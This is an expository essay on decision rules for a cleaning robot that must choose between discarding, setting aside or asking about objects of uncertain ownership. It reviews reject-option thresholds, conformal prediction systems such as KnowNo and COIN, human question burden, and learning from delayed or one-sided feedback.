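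*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule for losses of any size: decline if the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining. For the cleaning robot, answering means using the bin and declining means using the shelf, so it uses the shelf if $pL \geq h$.

A classifier that declines to decide leaves the case open. In learning to defer, a related approach, the system passes the case to an expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach, and states that the system should consult an expert only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

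Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same reasoning to robots that take spoken or written instructions. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot may carry it out, ask about it or refuse. Derner assigns a loss to each combination. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking about it costs 2, while asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction is either clear, with probability $x$, or unsafe, then carrying it out beats asking when

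$$20(1 - x) < x + 2(1 - x),$$

which means that $x$ must exceed 18/19, or about 95 percent. Derner also proves that a question is worthwhile only if its price, plus the expected cost of the decisions that follow the answer, is below the cost of the best choice without it. This is the condition that the phone failed above.

Derner fitted the system on 432 household instructions and tested it on 441 others, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The average loss per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when a simple prompt asked the models to choose an action and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the losses. The system carried out none of the unsafe instructions, but the simple prompt let through only one across all six configurations, so most of the reduction in loss came from avoiding other mistakes. However, the system carried out only 72 percent of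 the clear instructions, compared with 92 percent for the simple prompt, and needed eleven model answers per decision. Derner tested the decisions without having a robot carry them out.

### What setting aside preserves

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says a learning system should avoid actions with irrecoverable consequences, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The shelf helps because people can usually correct a mistake the robot makes with it. If the robot shelves a wrapper, somebody can throw it away next week.

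Putting an object on the shelf also lets the robot learn from what happens next. When the owner picks up her phone, the robot gains a reliable example of something that somebody wanted. If it had thrown the phone away, at best it would have received a report of a loss, and she might have assumed she had left the phone on the train. Each such example helps the robot judge later objects, a benefit that $h$ and $q$ don't include.

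An object that nobody collects is informative too. Suppose a drawing has an owner with probability 0.3, and that owners collect 90 percent of their things within a month. If the drawing is still there after a month, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 0.041.$$

After a second month the probability is about 0.004, which is below the threshold of 0.005, so the robot can throw the drawing away. Keeping the drawing on the shelf costs 10 cents a month and gives the robot information, as asking would, but more slowly. The second month is less informative than this calculation suggests, though, because an owner who didn't know where to look in the first month probably still doesn't, and a visitor who left a scarf behind may not be back for a year.

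Setting an object aside can also do harm. Someone may need her inhaler tonight, and a sandwich will not survive a month on a shelf. Papers that look like a mess may be in an order that only their owner understands. It is often best to leave such things where they are, an option the three-way rule omits. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to consider this option in their discussion of side effects. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better, and a system could start from that assumption.

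### Putting a number on a drawing

Unlike a phone, a child's drawing has no replacement price, so the figure of 20 for its loss is arbitrary. The threshold depends directly on that figure, so if the loss is actually 2,000, the robot should throw the drawing away only if the chance that it has an owner is below 1 in 20,000.

The robot does not need to know the value of each drawing to calculate the expected loss from binning it. It can use the average value, but not the typical value. Suppose that 99 in 100 drawings are worth 1 to their owners and the hundredth is worth 2,000, perhaps because the child who drew it has died. The average is then about 21, and nearly all of the expected loss comes from the rare, precious drawings. A robot that used the typical value of 1 would bin drawings with up to a 10 percent chance of having an owner, which is about 20 times the correct limit.

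Somebody still has to supply the loss figures. Derner describes the losses in *CATWAY* as a stated preference, and lists the lack of any survey of real operators as a limitation. Many systems avoid numbers. The desk-clearing robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* loads written cleaning rules before it touches anything, on the grounds that seeing an object on a desk does not justify discarding it. Written rules are easier for a household to agree on and correct than a list of numerical losses. They are also cruder, and when no rule mentions an object, the robot has to guess what losing it would mean.

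### Confidence at one in five thousand

The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. The robot should keep a phone whether it puts the chance that the phone has an owner at 30 or 60 percent. But if it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 100, it will throw the phone away, and the expected loss will be 5 dollars instead of the 5 cents it calculated.

Chow's rule is known to be vulnerable to such errors because it assumes that the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors. Language models can be poor sources of such estimates. Of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested, one gave every failed grasp a confidence rating of 50 out of 100, and another gave every failed grasp 100.

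Counting repeated answers does not solve the problem. Derner asked a model the same question ten times and used the share of each answer as its probability. The ten answers were unanimous in 74 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the configuration, so the method could barely tell a safe case from a slightly doubtful one. In two of the six configurations, it made the robot ask about every clear instruction in every test. A cleaning robot would have the same difficulty, because ten answers of "rubbish" look the same whether the chance of an owner is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the thresholds for drawings and phones both lie between those figures.

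An office with ten checks a year will need many years to gather enough evidence to confirm a figure as low as 1 in 5,000. Designers would probably do better to forbid the robot from ever throwing away phones, wallets and keys, and to use the calculation only for cheaper things.

### A shelf that fills up

The cost of keeping small objects out of caution adds up. If the robot shelves 40 doubtful objects every evening for 250 evenings, it will have shelved 10,000 objects at a cost of 1,000 dollars, the price of two phones. That may still be worth it if the expected losses it avoids are larger. But the cost per object rises above 10 cents as the shelf fills up, and by the three-thousandth receipt the robot has to use another room.

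A full shelf also makes setting aside less reversible. If $m$ is the probability that an owner fails to find her property there, the expected cost of setting it aside rises from $h$ to $h + mpL$. For the phone, which has a 95 percent chance of having an owner, a 2 percent chance that the owner overlooks it adds 9.50 to the cost. Setting aside receipts out of caution therefore makes phones more likely to be lost. A separate tray for valuables would help, as would a date after which the robot clears out items that are by then unlikely to have an owner.

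### Residents who disagree

The rule adds up losses as though one person bore them all. In a shared home, Ana may want to keep her old newspapers while Ben, who has to live with the clutter, wants the hallway clear. The robot could ask each of them to rate how much they would mind not getting their way, but both would have a reason to exaggerate. It seems fairer to let Ana decide whether her newspapers go in the bin and let Ben have a say in where she keeps them. This helps less when they own something jointly or when each claims it.

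*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how models choose in homes when human values conflict. Its benchmark has 8,707 synthetic household scenes in which a robot must pick one of several reasonable actions that favour different values. In one scene, which is close to the cleaning robot's problem, the robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal. It arrives with an empty bin while the owner is absorbed in a box of mementos. The task is to clear the area, but her attention to the box is good evidence that losing its contents would upset her. It also makes this a bad moment to interrupt her, so waiting may be better than asking or clearing.

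Han and colleagues do not report results for belongings separately, and none of the ten norms they use to classify actions concerns property. Across all scenes, the ten vision-language models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's behaviour over privacy. When the prompt named a value to put first, the models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time if they already favoured that value in the scene, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time if they favoured a different one. Picking at random would have scored about 20 percent.

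A household that told such a robot to put Ana's keepsakes before a tidy hallway could not count on it to comply. However, these were small open models, and further training raised one model's score on the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 percent. In Derner's tests, stating the losses in the prompt worked about as well as the full system for four of the six configurations when the instructions came from outside the household set. Keeping $L$ as a number in a separate program is still safer, because changing the number then changes the threshold regardless of the model's preferences.

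## Asking people about particular objects

A robot that can judge whether a question is worth asking still has to choose which objects to ask about. An office may hold hundreds of objects whose ownership is unclear, and the staff will answer only a few questions. Robotics researchers have used two methods in particular. One selects the question whose answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty most. The other, conformal prediction, uses past cases with known answers to determine when the robot's best guess is too unreliable to act on.

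### Choosing the most informative question

The expected information gain of a question is the robot's uncertainty before it asks, minus its average uncertainty after it hears the answer. Let $U$ be the unknown owner of an object, $A$ the answer, and $H$ the entropy in bits. Then

$$IG = H(U) - \mathbb{E}_A[H(U \mid A)] = H(A) - H(A \mid U).$$

The last expression is often easier to use. $H(A)$ measures how hard the answer is to predict, and $H(A \mid U)$ measures how unreliable people's answers are. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be Ana's or Ben's. If people always answer correctly, a question about the mug provides 1 bit of information. If they are right 75 percent of the time, it provides 0.19 bits, and if they are only guessing, it provides none.

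*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends information gain because it favours questions that people can answer. An older method, volume removal, could lead a robot to show someone several identical movements and ask which was best.

*Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) presents ActOwL, a system that uses information gain to learn who owns what. It starts with a map of the objects, a description of each one's colour, size and shape, and a list of possible owners. A language model uses the objects' names to sort them into those that people usually share, such as a refrigerator, and those that individuals own. The robot asks only about the second group.

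ActOwL assumes that one person's things tend to lie close together and look alike, so an answer about one object is also evidence about others. It keeps 100 guesses about how the objects divide among the owners, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence. To evaluate a possible question, it simulates ten answers under each guess and calculates how much they would change the weights. It then asks about the object with the largest expected change, updates its guesses using the real answer, and repeats.

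In a simulated home with three people and 12 objects, ActOwL learned who owned what with fewer questions than the alternatives. In a harder simulation with 20 objects, the language model wrongly classified boxes as shared, so the robot never asked about them and did worse than a version without this classification step. Leaving out objects reduces the number of questions, but people's answers then can't correct mistakes about those objects.

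The third test took place in a real laboratory with seven people and 48 objects. Many of the objects looked alike, and ActOwL did only slightly better than versions that chose questions at random or even chose the least informative question. In each test, learning typically levelled off only after the robot had asked about most of the objects (9 questions for 12 objects, 16 for 20, and 40 for 48).

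Information gain also depends on what the robot is trying to learn. Finding out who owns the phone in the 20-person corridor would remove more than 4 bits of uncertainty, but the robot should keep the phone whoever owns it. Asking about a napkin that is equally likely to belong to Ana or to nobody would remove only 1 bit, but the answer may determine whether the robot throws it away.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

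Information gain ranks the possible questions but does not determine when the robot can safely stop asking. Conformal prediction provides a rule for stopping, in four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of objects with known owners. For each object, subtract the model's confidence in the true owner from 1. The result is the nonconformity score, which is high when the model gave the true owner little confidence.
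2. Sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
3. For a new object, form an answer set of all the people in whom the model has a confidence of at least $1-q$.
4. If the set contains exactly one person, treat that person as the owner. Otherwise, ask.

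Suppose there are nine calibration objects with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and the designer accepts an error rate of 20 percent. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth score, 0.45, and the set includes everyone to whom the model gives a confidence of at least 0.55. If the model gives a new mug 0.80 for Ana, 0.60 for Ben and 0.10 for Dana, the set contains Ana and Ben, so the robot asks. If it gives a notebook 0.90 for Ana and 0.20 for the others, the set contains only Ana, so the robot treats the notebook as hers.

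If the new object resembles the nine calibration objects, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than $q$, which means the true owner is in the set. The set therefore contains the owner at least 80 percent of the time.

This argument does not require the model's confidence to be accurate, so the method is attractive for language models, whose stated confidence is often poor. A model that gives every object the same confidence will still produce sets that contain the owner often enough, but the sets will be so large that the robot will ask about everything.

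### From KnowNo to household objects

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. In one example of its system, KnowNo, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system uses the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. It scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

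If the answer set contains a single step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the options, and the person picks one or stops the robot. As long as people choose correctly, the robot can fail only when the right step is missing from the set, so a guarantee that the set contains the right step also guarantees that the robot completes the task. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo achieved the chosen success rate with 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

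A task with several steps needs a different calculation. If the robot had a 90 percent chance of getting each of five independent steps right, it would complete the whole task only 59 percent of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one case and uses the model's lowest confidence in any correct step as the confidence for the sequence.

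Later work tried to improve the confidence scores. *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) describes KnowNo as a basic starting point and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible. More accurate scores should lead to smaller sets and fewer questions. For a cleaning robot, the closest successor is COIN, which applies conformal prediction directly to ownership (*Whose Is This?*, May 2026).

### Thirty-four objects and 28 questions

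COIN gives a language model, GPT-4o, each resident's role and occupation, a summary of who has used an object, and information about nearby and similar objects. The model returns a separate confidence between 0 and 1 for each resident. COIN then forms an answer set with an accepted error rate of 20 percent.

COIN scores each object's uncertainty as 1 minus the average confidence across the people in its set. It asks about the object with the highest uncertainty, gives the answer to the language model as context for the remaining objects, and repeats the process. For example, an object whose set contains only Ana, with a confidence of 0.58, has an uncertainty of 0.42, while an object whose set contains Ana and Ben, each with 0.95, has an uncertainty of 0.05. COIN would ask about the first object before the second, whereas KnowNo's rule would ask only about the second. COIN's rule makes sense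 when objects can have joint owners, but the size of the set no longer determines whether the robot asks.

The test used a simulated home with three residents (a father, a mother and their son), 34 objects and 3,425 interactions recorded over seven days. The researchers assigned the owners themselves. Some objects had one user, some had borrowers, and some had several owners who used them about equally. The system's answer for an object counted as correct only if it named exactly the right owners.

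| Method | Objects with exactly the right owners | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| COIN | 98.8% | 28.4 |
| COIN without usage history | 98.8% | 32.5 |
| COIN without residents' roles | 98.5% | 33.3 |
| ActOwL | 67.4% | 19.7 |
| Most frequent user | 64.7% | 0 |
| Most recent user | 58.8% | 0 |
| COIN without questions | 57.4% | 0 |

COIN's accuracy is impressive, but it asked people about 84 percent of the objects. Without questions, it did about as well as a rule that the last person to use an object owns it. That rule is perfect for objects with a single user but fails for nearly all those with several owners. Information about the residents and information about their habits each saved four or five questions, but most of the accuracy came from people's answers.

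A system that asked about 28.4 objects at random, always got correct answers, and used COIN's unaided guesses for the remaining 5.6 would be right about 93 percent of the time. COIN's method of choosing questions and learning from the answers therefore seems to have added about 6 percentage points. The questions raised the number of correct objects from 19.5 to 33.6, or one extra correct object for every two questions, so many of the questions must have confirmed what the system already believed.

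The comparison with ActOwL is less certain. The paper reports accuracy separately for the three types of object, and ActOwL's figures give a total of about 76 percent, not the reported 67.4. The same calculation reproduces the reported totals for COIN and for the methods that ask no questions. ActOwL is also at a disadvantage because it can assign an object to one person or to everybody, but not to two people out of three.

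COIN asks so many questions partly because of its stopping rule. The robot stops only when it is as certain about every remaining object as it was about the most certain 5 percent of calibration cases. If the new objects resemble the calibration cases, only one or two of the 34 will meet that standard at the start. A looser rule would reduce the number of questions but make the robot somewhat less accurate. Better use of common sense might avoid some questions without reducing accuracy, since COIN also asked about sofas and beds, which families obviously share.

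A cleaning robot would have to ask more often than this test suggests. A family's laptop keeps the same owner for years, so one answer about it stays useful, but the robot finds different stray objects every evening. If it asked about 84 percent of the 40 doubtful objects an evening in the earlier invented example, it would ask 8,400 questions a year. Those questions would cost 8,400 dollars, compared with 1,000 dollars for putting everything on the shelf.

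COIN would also have trouble telling rubbish from a visitor's belongings. It chooses only among the people on its list, and its instructions for writing questions suggest naming one or two likely owners and offering "someone else". If a person replies that an object belongs to a visitor, COIN will normally record that no resident owns it. It would record the same thing if told that the object was rubbish, and it may do so if the reply is too vague to interpret. A cleaning robot that threw away whatever no resident owned would therefore throw away a visitor's scarf, even after being told that it belonged to a visitor.

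### What the guarantee covers

*Whose Is This?* states that the answer set will contain all of an object's true owners at least 80 percent of the time. The formula for the score appears to support only a weaker claim. For an object with several owners, COIN uses the owner in whom the model has the most confidence:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \max_{u \,\in\, \text{true owners}} s_u,$$

where $s_u$ is the confidence for person $u$. This score is at most $q$ whenever at least one owner has a confidence of $1-q$ or more. So the method secures the presence of one owner in the set, and the others may be missing.

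Suppose Bob and Mary own a tablet together, and the model gives Bob 0.95 and Mary 0.40. The score is 0.05, which counts as excellent in the calibration set. But if an owner needs at least 0.55 to be included in the set of predicted owners, that set contains only Bob. The same could happen with every jointly owned object without violating the formula's guarantee.

Replacing the maximum with the minimum would fix the problem. The score for the tablet would then be 0.60, and a score would be at most $q$ only if every owner were in the set. However, $q$ would be larger, so the sets would be larger and the robot would probably ask more questions. In the simulation, COIN correctly identified the owners of all the jointly owned objects after asking its questions, so the weakness in the guarantee did not show up in the measured accuracy.

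Having one owner in the set is enough to stop a cleaning robot from throwing away the tablet on its own initiative, but not when the robot asks for permission. Bob may be happy to throw out the old newspapers, and if Mary is missing from the set, the robot will not ask her.

Even a correct formula guarantees only an average across all objects. If one object in 20 is a keepsake, a robot could miss the owner of every keepsake and still meet a 90 percent guarantee, as long as it covered 95 percent of everything else. The average also combines the objects the robot asks about with those it handles alone. If the robot is wrong about 20 of 100 objects and asks about 60, all 20 errors could be among the 40 it handles alone, so it would be wrong about half of them.

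The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Technically, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. Hiring people, moving desks or holding a party can easily break this condition. A robot calibrated on ordinary weekdays might be badly wrong the morning after a party, when there are far more cups and many belong to visitors.

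Calibration itself requires answers from people. KnowNo used about 400 labelled cases. An office that answered ten questions a year would take 40 years to supply that many, and few of the original staff would be left by then. Very low error rates need even more cases. With $N$ cases, the smallest usable $\alpha$ is $1/(N+1)$, because below that the required position is past the last score and every set must include everyone. If a household wanted the owner to be missing from the set no more than once in 5,000 cases, it would need at least 4,999 calibration cases.

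### What the questions are like to answer

The number of questions is only part of the burden, since people may mind ten well-timed questions less than three awkward ones. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied how people experience questions about their belongings. Its system uses smart glasses to share the wearer's view with a household robot. If the wearer is drinking from a cup, the robot might ask what she usually drinks from it.

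Eighteen people each tidied three boxes of five objects in a simulated home. With one box they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, with another the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the third it asked while they worked. The robot could ask up to three questions per object. After each box, the participants rated the experience on seven-point scales, with higher numbers meaning a greater burden.

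| | People volunteer information | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly between teaching methods, although 18 participants may well be too few to detect a modest difference. The method mainly changed which part of the job was tiresome. People who volunteered information had to guess what the robot needed, and several said they would never have thought to mention ordinary facts such as what they used a laptop for. People who answered questions after the task didn't have to guess, but they did have to think back, and one returned to the table to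 look at an object before answering.

Questions during the task were the most popular, even though they had the highest score for interruption. The evidence on interruption is weak, because a test across all three conditions was not statistically significant and a direct comparison between questions during and after the task only just reached significance. One participant found the many detailed questions disruptive, and another had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first one. Some preferred to finish the job and answer in comfort, whereas one said they would accept a few interruptions to avoid worrying later about what the robot had missed.

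People also wanted to know what the robot had learned. After an answer, it said only that it had remembered. A robot that misunderstands an answer about someone's belongings may act on the mistake weeks later. Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot repeat back the object, the fact and any qualification, such as "usually", and let the person correct it.

The study did not measure whether the robot learned the right facts. The participants were also pretending to own the objects, so they had nothing to lose. People with something precious of their own in the box, such as a grandmother's ring, would probably put up with more questions.

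The office robot works in the evening, after the staff have gone home, so it will usually have to ask its questions later. The shelf helps the owner remember, because she can look at the object while she answers. A photograph of where the robot found it would also help. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that a system keep location cues, with permission, for later questions. The questions also need careful wording, because the language model in the ActOwL laboratory test sometimes described objects as near each other when they were not, and such a mistake could send someone to the wrong laptop.

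### One person and many robots

The burden grows when a company employs a few people to help a whole fleet of robots. Even if each robot asks a reasonable number of questions, together they can ask far more than those people can answer. Suppose 100 robots each ask 33 questions an evening and each answer takes 20 seconds. Answering them all would take more than 18 hours. One person working a four-hour shift could answer about 720 of the 3,300 questions, or 22 percent.

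*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque et al., 2022) gave an early formal treatment of this problem. It is named after DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method in which a robot learns from a growing collection of human corrections. In their setting, many robots share a few human supervisors, who take control of the robots with the highest priority scores. The whole fleet then learns from what the supervisors did, so help for one robot can improve all of them. Hoque and colleagues measured the return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance relative to the amount of help it receives. In experiments that included simulations with 100 robots, their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, depending on the task.

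KnowNo's rule triggers a question whenever the answer set is too uncertain, even if the supervisor has 3,000 other questions waiting. A fleet therefore needs to rank its questions as well as apply a threshold. The most valuable object is not necessarily the best one to ask about. At the prices given earlier, a question about a broken office chair can save up to 5 dollars in storage, while one about a phone saves at most 10 cents of shelf space.

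The shelf also makes waiting for an answer less of a problem. A robot arm stuck halfway through a task may stand idle until a supervisor responds, but a cleaning robot can set an object aside, keep working and get the answer the next day.

Sharing supervisors works better for some questions than for others. A remote worker can see through the robot's camera that a crumpled bag is empty, and her answer may help every robot in the fleet. But she cannot tell whether a chipped cup is somebody's favourite. Only a few people in that office can answer that, so hiring more remote workers will not reduce the number of questions those people receive.

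## What an occasional check reveals and what it misses

Asking about one object at a time quickly uses up people's patience. In the original example, people instead say now and then whether they have lost anything. Each such question covers every object the robot has thrown away since the last one, so it takes very little effort per object. But the answers arrive late, and they depend on who was asked and what those people happened to notice.

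### A weekly question, worked through

Suppose a robot discards 40 objects a day, and 1 in 200 belongs to somebody who wants it. The robot discards 280 objects a week and causes an average of 1.4 losses. If people promptly notice half of their losses, asking "Did you lose anything?" each week brings in an average of 0.7 reports. If the losses are independent, the chance of a week without any report is $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50$.

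The chance of a week without any loss is $e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$, so about half of the weeks without a report include at least one loss that nobody noticed.

A "yes" is also hard to use, because any of the 280 discards could have caused it. Before the question, each discarded object has a 0.5 percent chance of belonging to somebody. A "yes" alone raises that to about 0.75 percent, and a "no" lowers it to 0.25 percent. The answer removes about 0.4 of the 12.7 bits of uncertainty about which of the week's discards had owners.

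A follow-up question about what the person lost helps far more. If the robot photographs everything it throws away, an answer like "my grey scarf" will probably match one or two pictures. The photographs also protect the robot from false reports, since someone who left a scarf on the train may well blame the robot.

### Late reports and missing ones

People notice within an hour that a phone is missing, but they may not notice a missing winter coat until November. By then the robot may have changed its rule for coats, and the report will look like evidence against the new rule even though the robot discarded the coat under the old one.

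Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a general version of this difficulty. A learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, each reward arrives after a random delay, and the learner sees only the total that arrives in each round. Their solution is to change actions rarely. For the cleaning robot, an action could be a whole rule for discarding things:

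1. Use each candidate rule for a long stretch, so that most reports during the stretch concern that rule.
2. Average the results for each rule, and drop any rule that is clearly worse than the best one.
3. Use one of the surviving rules for a while and ignore the reports, so that late ones do not affect the next comparison.
4. Repeat with longer stretches and a smaller tolerance for differences.

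With $K$ rules, $T$ rounds and a known average delay $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, the total shortfall compared with always using the best rule is of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau],$$

provided the delays have a known upper limit that is not too long. The delay adds a fixed amount and does not multiply the rest.

That is encouraging, but the cleaning robot would still learn slowly. If one rule leads to 0.7 reports a week and another to 0.35, the robot needs about 34 weeks under each rule before the expected difference is twice its standard error. The comparison would then show which rule was better without identifying which objects had owners.

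Pike-Burke and colleagues' model also assumes that every reward arrives eventually, whereas some losses never lead to a report. An average of 0.7 reports a week could mean 1.4 losses of which people notice half, or 7 losses of which they notice a tenth. No one can tell which from the reports alone. Medicine has the same problem with side effects. When a trial reports finding none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to state how common a side effect is.

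People also notice the loss of some kinds of objects more often than others. Owners notice nearly every missing phone but may notice few missing drawings. A robot that learned only from reports would therefore learn to treat drawings as fairly safe to throw away. This would happen even if the robot did not adapt its behaviour to what people notice.

For visitors whom nobody asks, the share is zero. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99 percent of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10 percent is much weaker evidence. An office could send the question to everyone on its visitor list.

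### "Did you lose anything?" or "How many things did you lose?"

Asking for a number takes hardly any more effort than asking for a yes or no, and it can be much more useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) compared the two kinds of answer for a learner that receives feedback on stretches of work rather than single actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to settings with too many situations to list.

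In both papers, an episode of $H$ steps consists of $m$ equal segments, and no single reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size. If the learner receives a yes or no for each segment, its total shortfall includes the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

If $H r_{\max}$ is 12, the exponential factor is about 403 for one answer per episode, 7.4 for three answers and 2.7 for six. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable in some problems. If the learner receives a noisy total for each segment instead, the number of segments hardly matters.

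A yes-or-no answer is a poor measure when nearly every answer is the same. Imagine a careless robot that causes 14 losses a week, of which people report 7. Somebody will answer "yes" in 99.9 percent of weeks. If the robot halves its losses, somebody will still answer "yes" in 97 percent of weeks, so the improvement barely shows, but the average number of reports falls from 7 to 3.5. For the robot with 0.7 reports a week, counting reports adds less information, because two or more arrive in only about 16 percent of weeks.

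Liu and colleagues also tried letting the learner decide where to divide an episode. In their analysis, this brought no substantial benefit, and equal segments gave the best guarantee. An office that wants to ask more often can probably space the questions evenly.

### Three other checks

People can also inspect the bin, watch what owners reclaim from a box, or correct the robot as it acts, and each of these checks reveals different errors.

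| Check | Belongings thrown away | Rubbish kept | Can the owner still get the object back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly question | Those that people notice and report | No | Rarely |
| Random inspection before disposal | Those in the sample that the inspector recognises | No | Yes |
| Watching what owners reclaim from a box | No | Partly, from what nobody collects | Yes |
| Correction in the act | Those that somebody sees in time | Those that somebody sees | Yes |

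If somebody inspects ten randomly chosen objects from the bin each week before the bags leave the building, they will find a belonging about once every 20 weeks in the worked example. That is far less often than the weekly question produces a report, but each find identifies the object exactly and doesn't depend on the owner noticing a loss. The inspector has to recognise the object as a belonging, which is easy if it's a phone and hard if it's a napkin with a sketch on it. Sending everyone photographs of the ten objects would help.

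Inspection can also show how many losses the weekly question misses. If inspectors find that 1 discarded object in 200 has an owner while people report a loss for only 1 in 400, people are noticing about half. But inspectors checking ten objects a week would need nearly four years to find ten belongings, so the estimate would be rough for a long time.

The most informative check is when someone corrects the robot in the act, because the object is still in its gripper and the person may give a reason. Such a correction can also reveal that the robot is keeping things it should discard, as when someone tells it to stop saving banana skins. But the office robot works in the evening, so there is rarely anyone to correct it.

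The reclaim box provides labels without anyone answering a question, but only for objects the robot put there. If the robot sets aside phones and bins every napkin, it will keep getting evidence about phones and get none about napkins.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, introduced a model of this one-sided feedback, in which a learner accepts or rejects a series of items and learns the right answer only for those it accepts. *Apple Tasting* by Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) describes this as choosing between tasting an apple and discarding it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the second. The paper gives spam filters as a practical example, since users often don't check the emails that a filter has removed.

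For the cleaning robot, tasting means setting an object aside and seeing whether anyone claims it. Let $T$ be the number of objects. Imagine a learner that finds out the truth about every object and, while learning, wrongly keeps at most $M_+$ pieces of rubbish and wrongly discards at most $M_-$ belongings. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner that finds out only about the objects it keeps and makes an expected number of mistakes of at most

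$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

The conversion is simple. Whenever the original learner would discard an object, the new one keeps it anyway with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This leads to two kinds of extra mistake:

- The learner keeps up to about $\varepsilon T$ pieces of rubbish as tests.
- It goes on discarding a kind of belonging until it happens to test one, which takes about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. It has to correct up to $M_-$ such errors, so it loses about $M_-/\varepsilon$ belongings.

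The sum is smallest when the two numbers are equal, at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{M_-/T}$. If the robot handles 10,000 objects a year and $M_-$ is 4, it should test 2 percent of the objects it would otherwise throw away. In the worst case it will keep about 200 pieces of rubbish as tests and lose about 200 belongings.

Nobody would accept 200 lost belongings to avoid storing 200 wrappers. The theorem counts all mistakes equally, but the same reasoning works with unequal losses. If losing a belonging costs 20 dollars and storing an object costs 10 cents, the best probability is

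$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 4}{0.10 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.28.$$

The robot would then lose about 14 belongings in the worst case and store about 2,800 objects as tests. If every belonging were worth 500 dollars, the formula would give a value above 1, so the robot should throw nothing away. An office with mixed objects could use a different probability for each kind.

### Why some offices are harder to learn

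Raman and colleagues assumed that some rule available to the learner fits every object. They found three possibilities for the number of mistakes as the number of objects, $T$, increases: it can stay below a fixed limit, grow with $\sqrt{T}$ or grow in proportion to $T$.

How quickly mistakes accumulate depends on what the robot has to discover. Suppose there are endless kinds of object and exactly one is rubbish. The robot can keep everything until it finds an object that nobody wants, then discard that kind, making only one mistake. Now suppose exactly one kind is worth keeping. A robot that learned whether every object was worth keeping, including those it discarded, could again make only one mistake. But if it learns only from what it keeps, the number of mistakes may grow with $\sqrt{T}$. A real office is closer to the second case, because most stray objects on the floor are rubbish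 and a few unusual ones are not.

Keeping objects at random is especially useful when no rule fits perfectly. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* compares learners with and without random choices when even the best rule makes $k$ mistakes on $T$ objects. For the harder problems that are still learnable, mistakes grow roughly as $k + \sqrt{T}$ with random choices and as $\sqrt{kT}$ without them. With 10,000 objects and $k = 100$, that is about 200 mistakes compared with 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

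In these results, someone else decides the order in which the objects arrive. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order. They found four possible patterns as the number of objects increases: the number of mistakes stays within a fixed limit, grows without limit but at most logarithmically, grows roughly with the square root of the number of objects, or grows in proportion to it.

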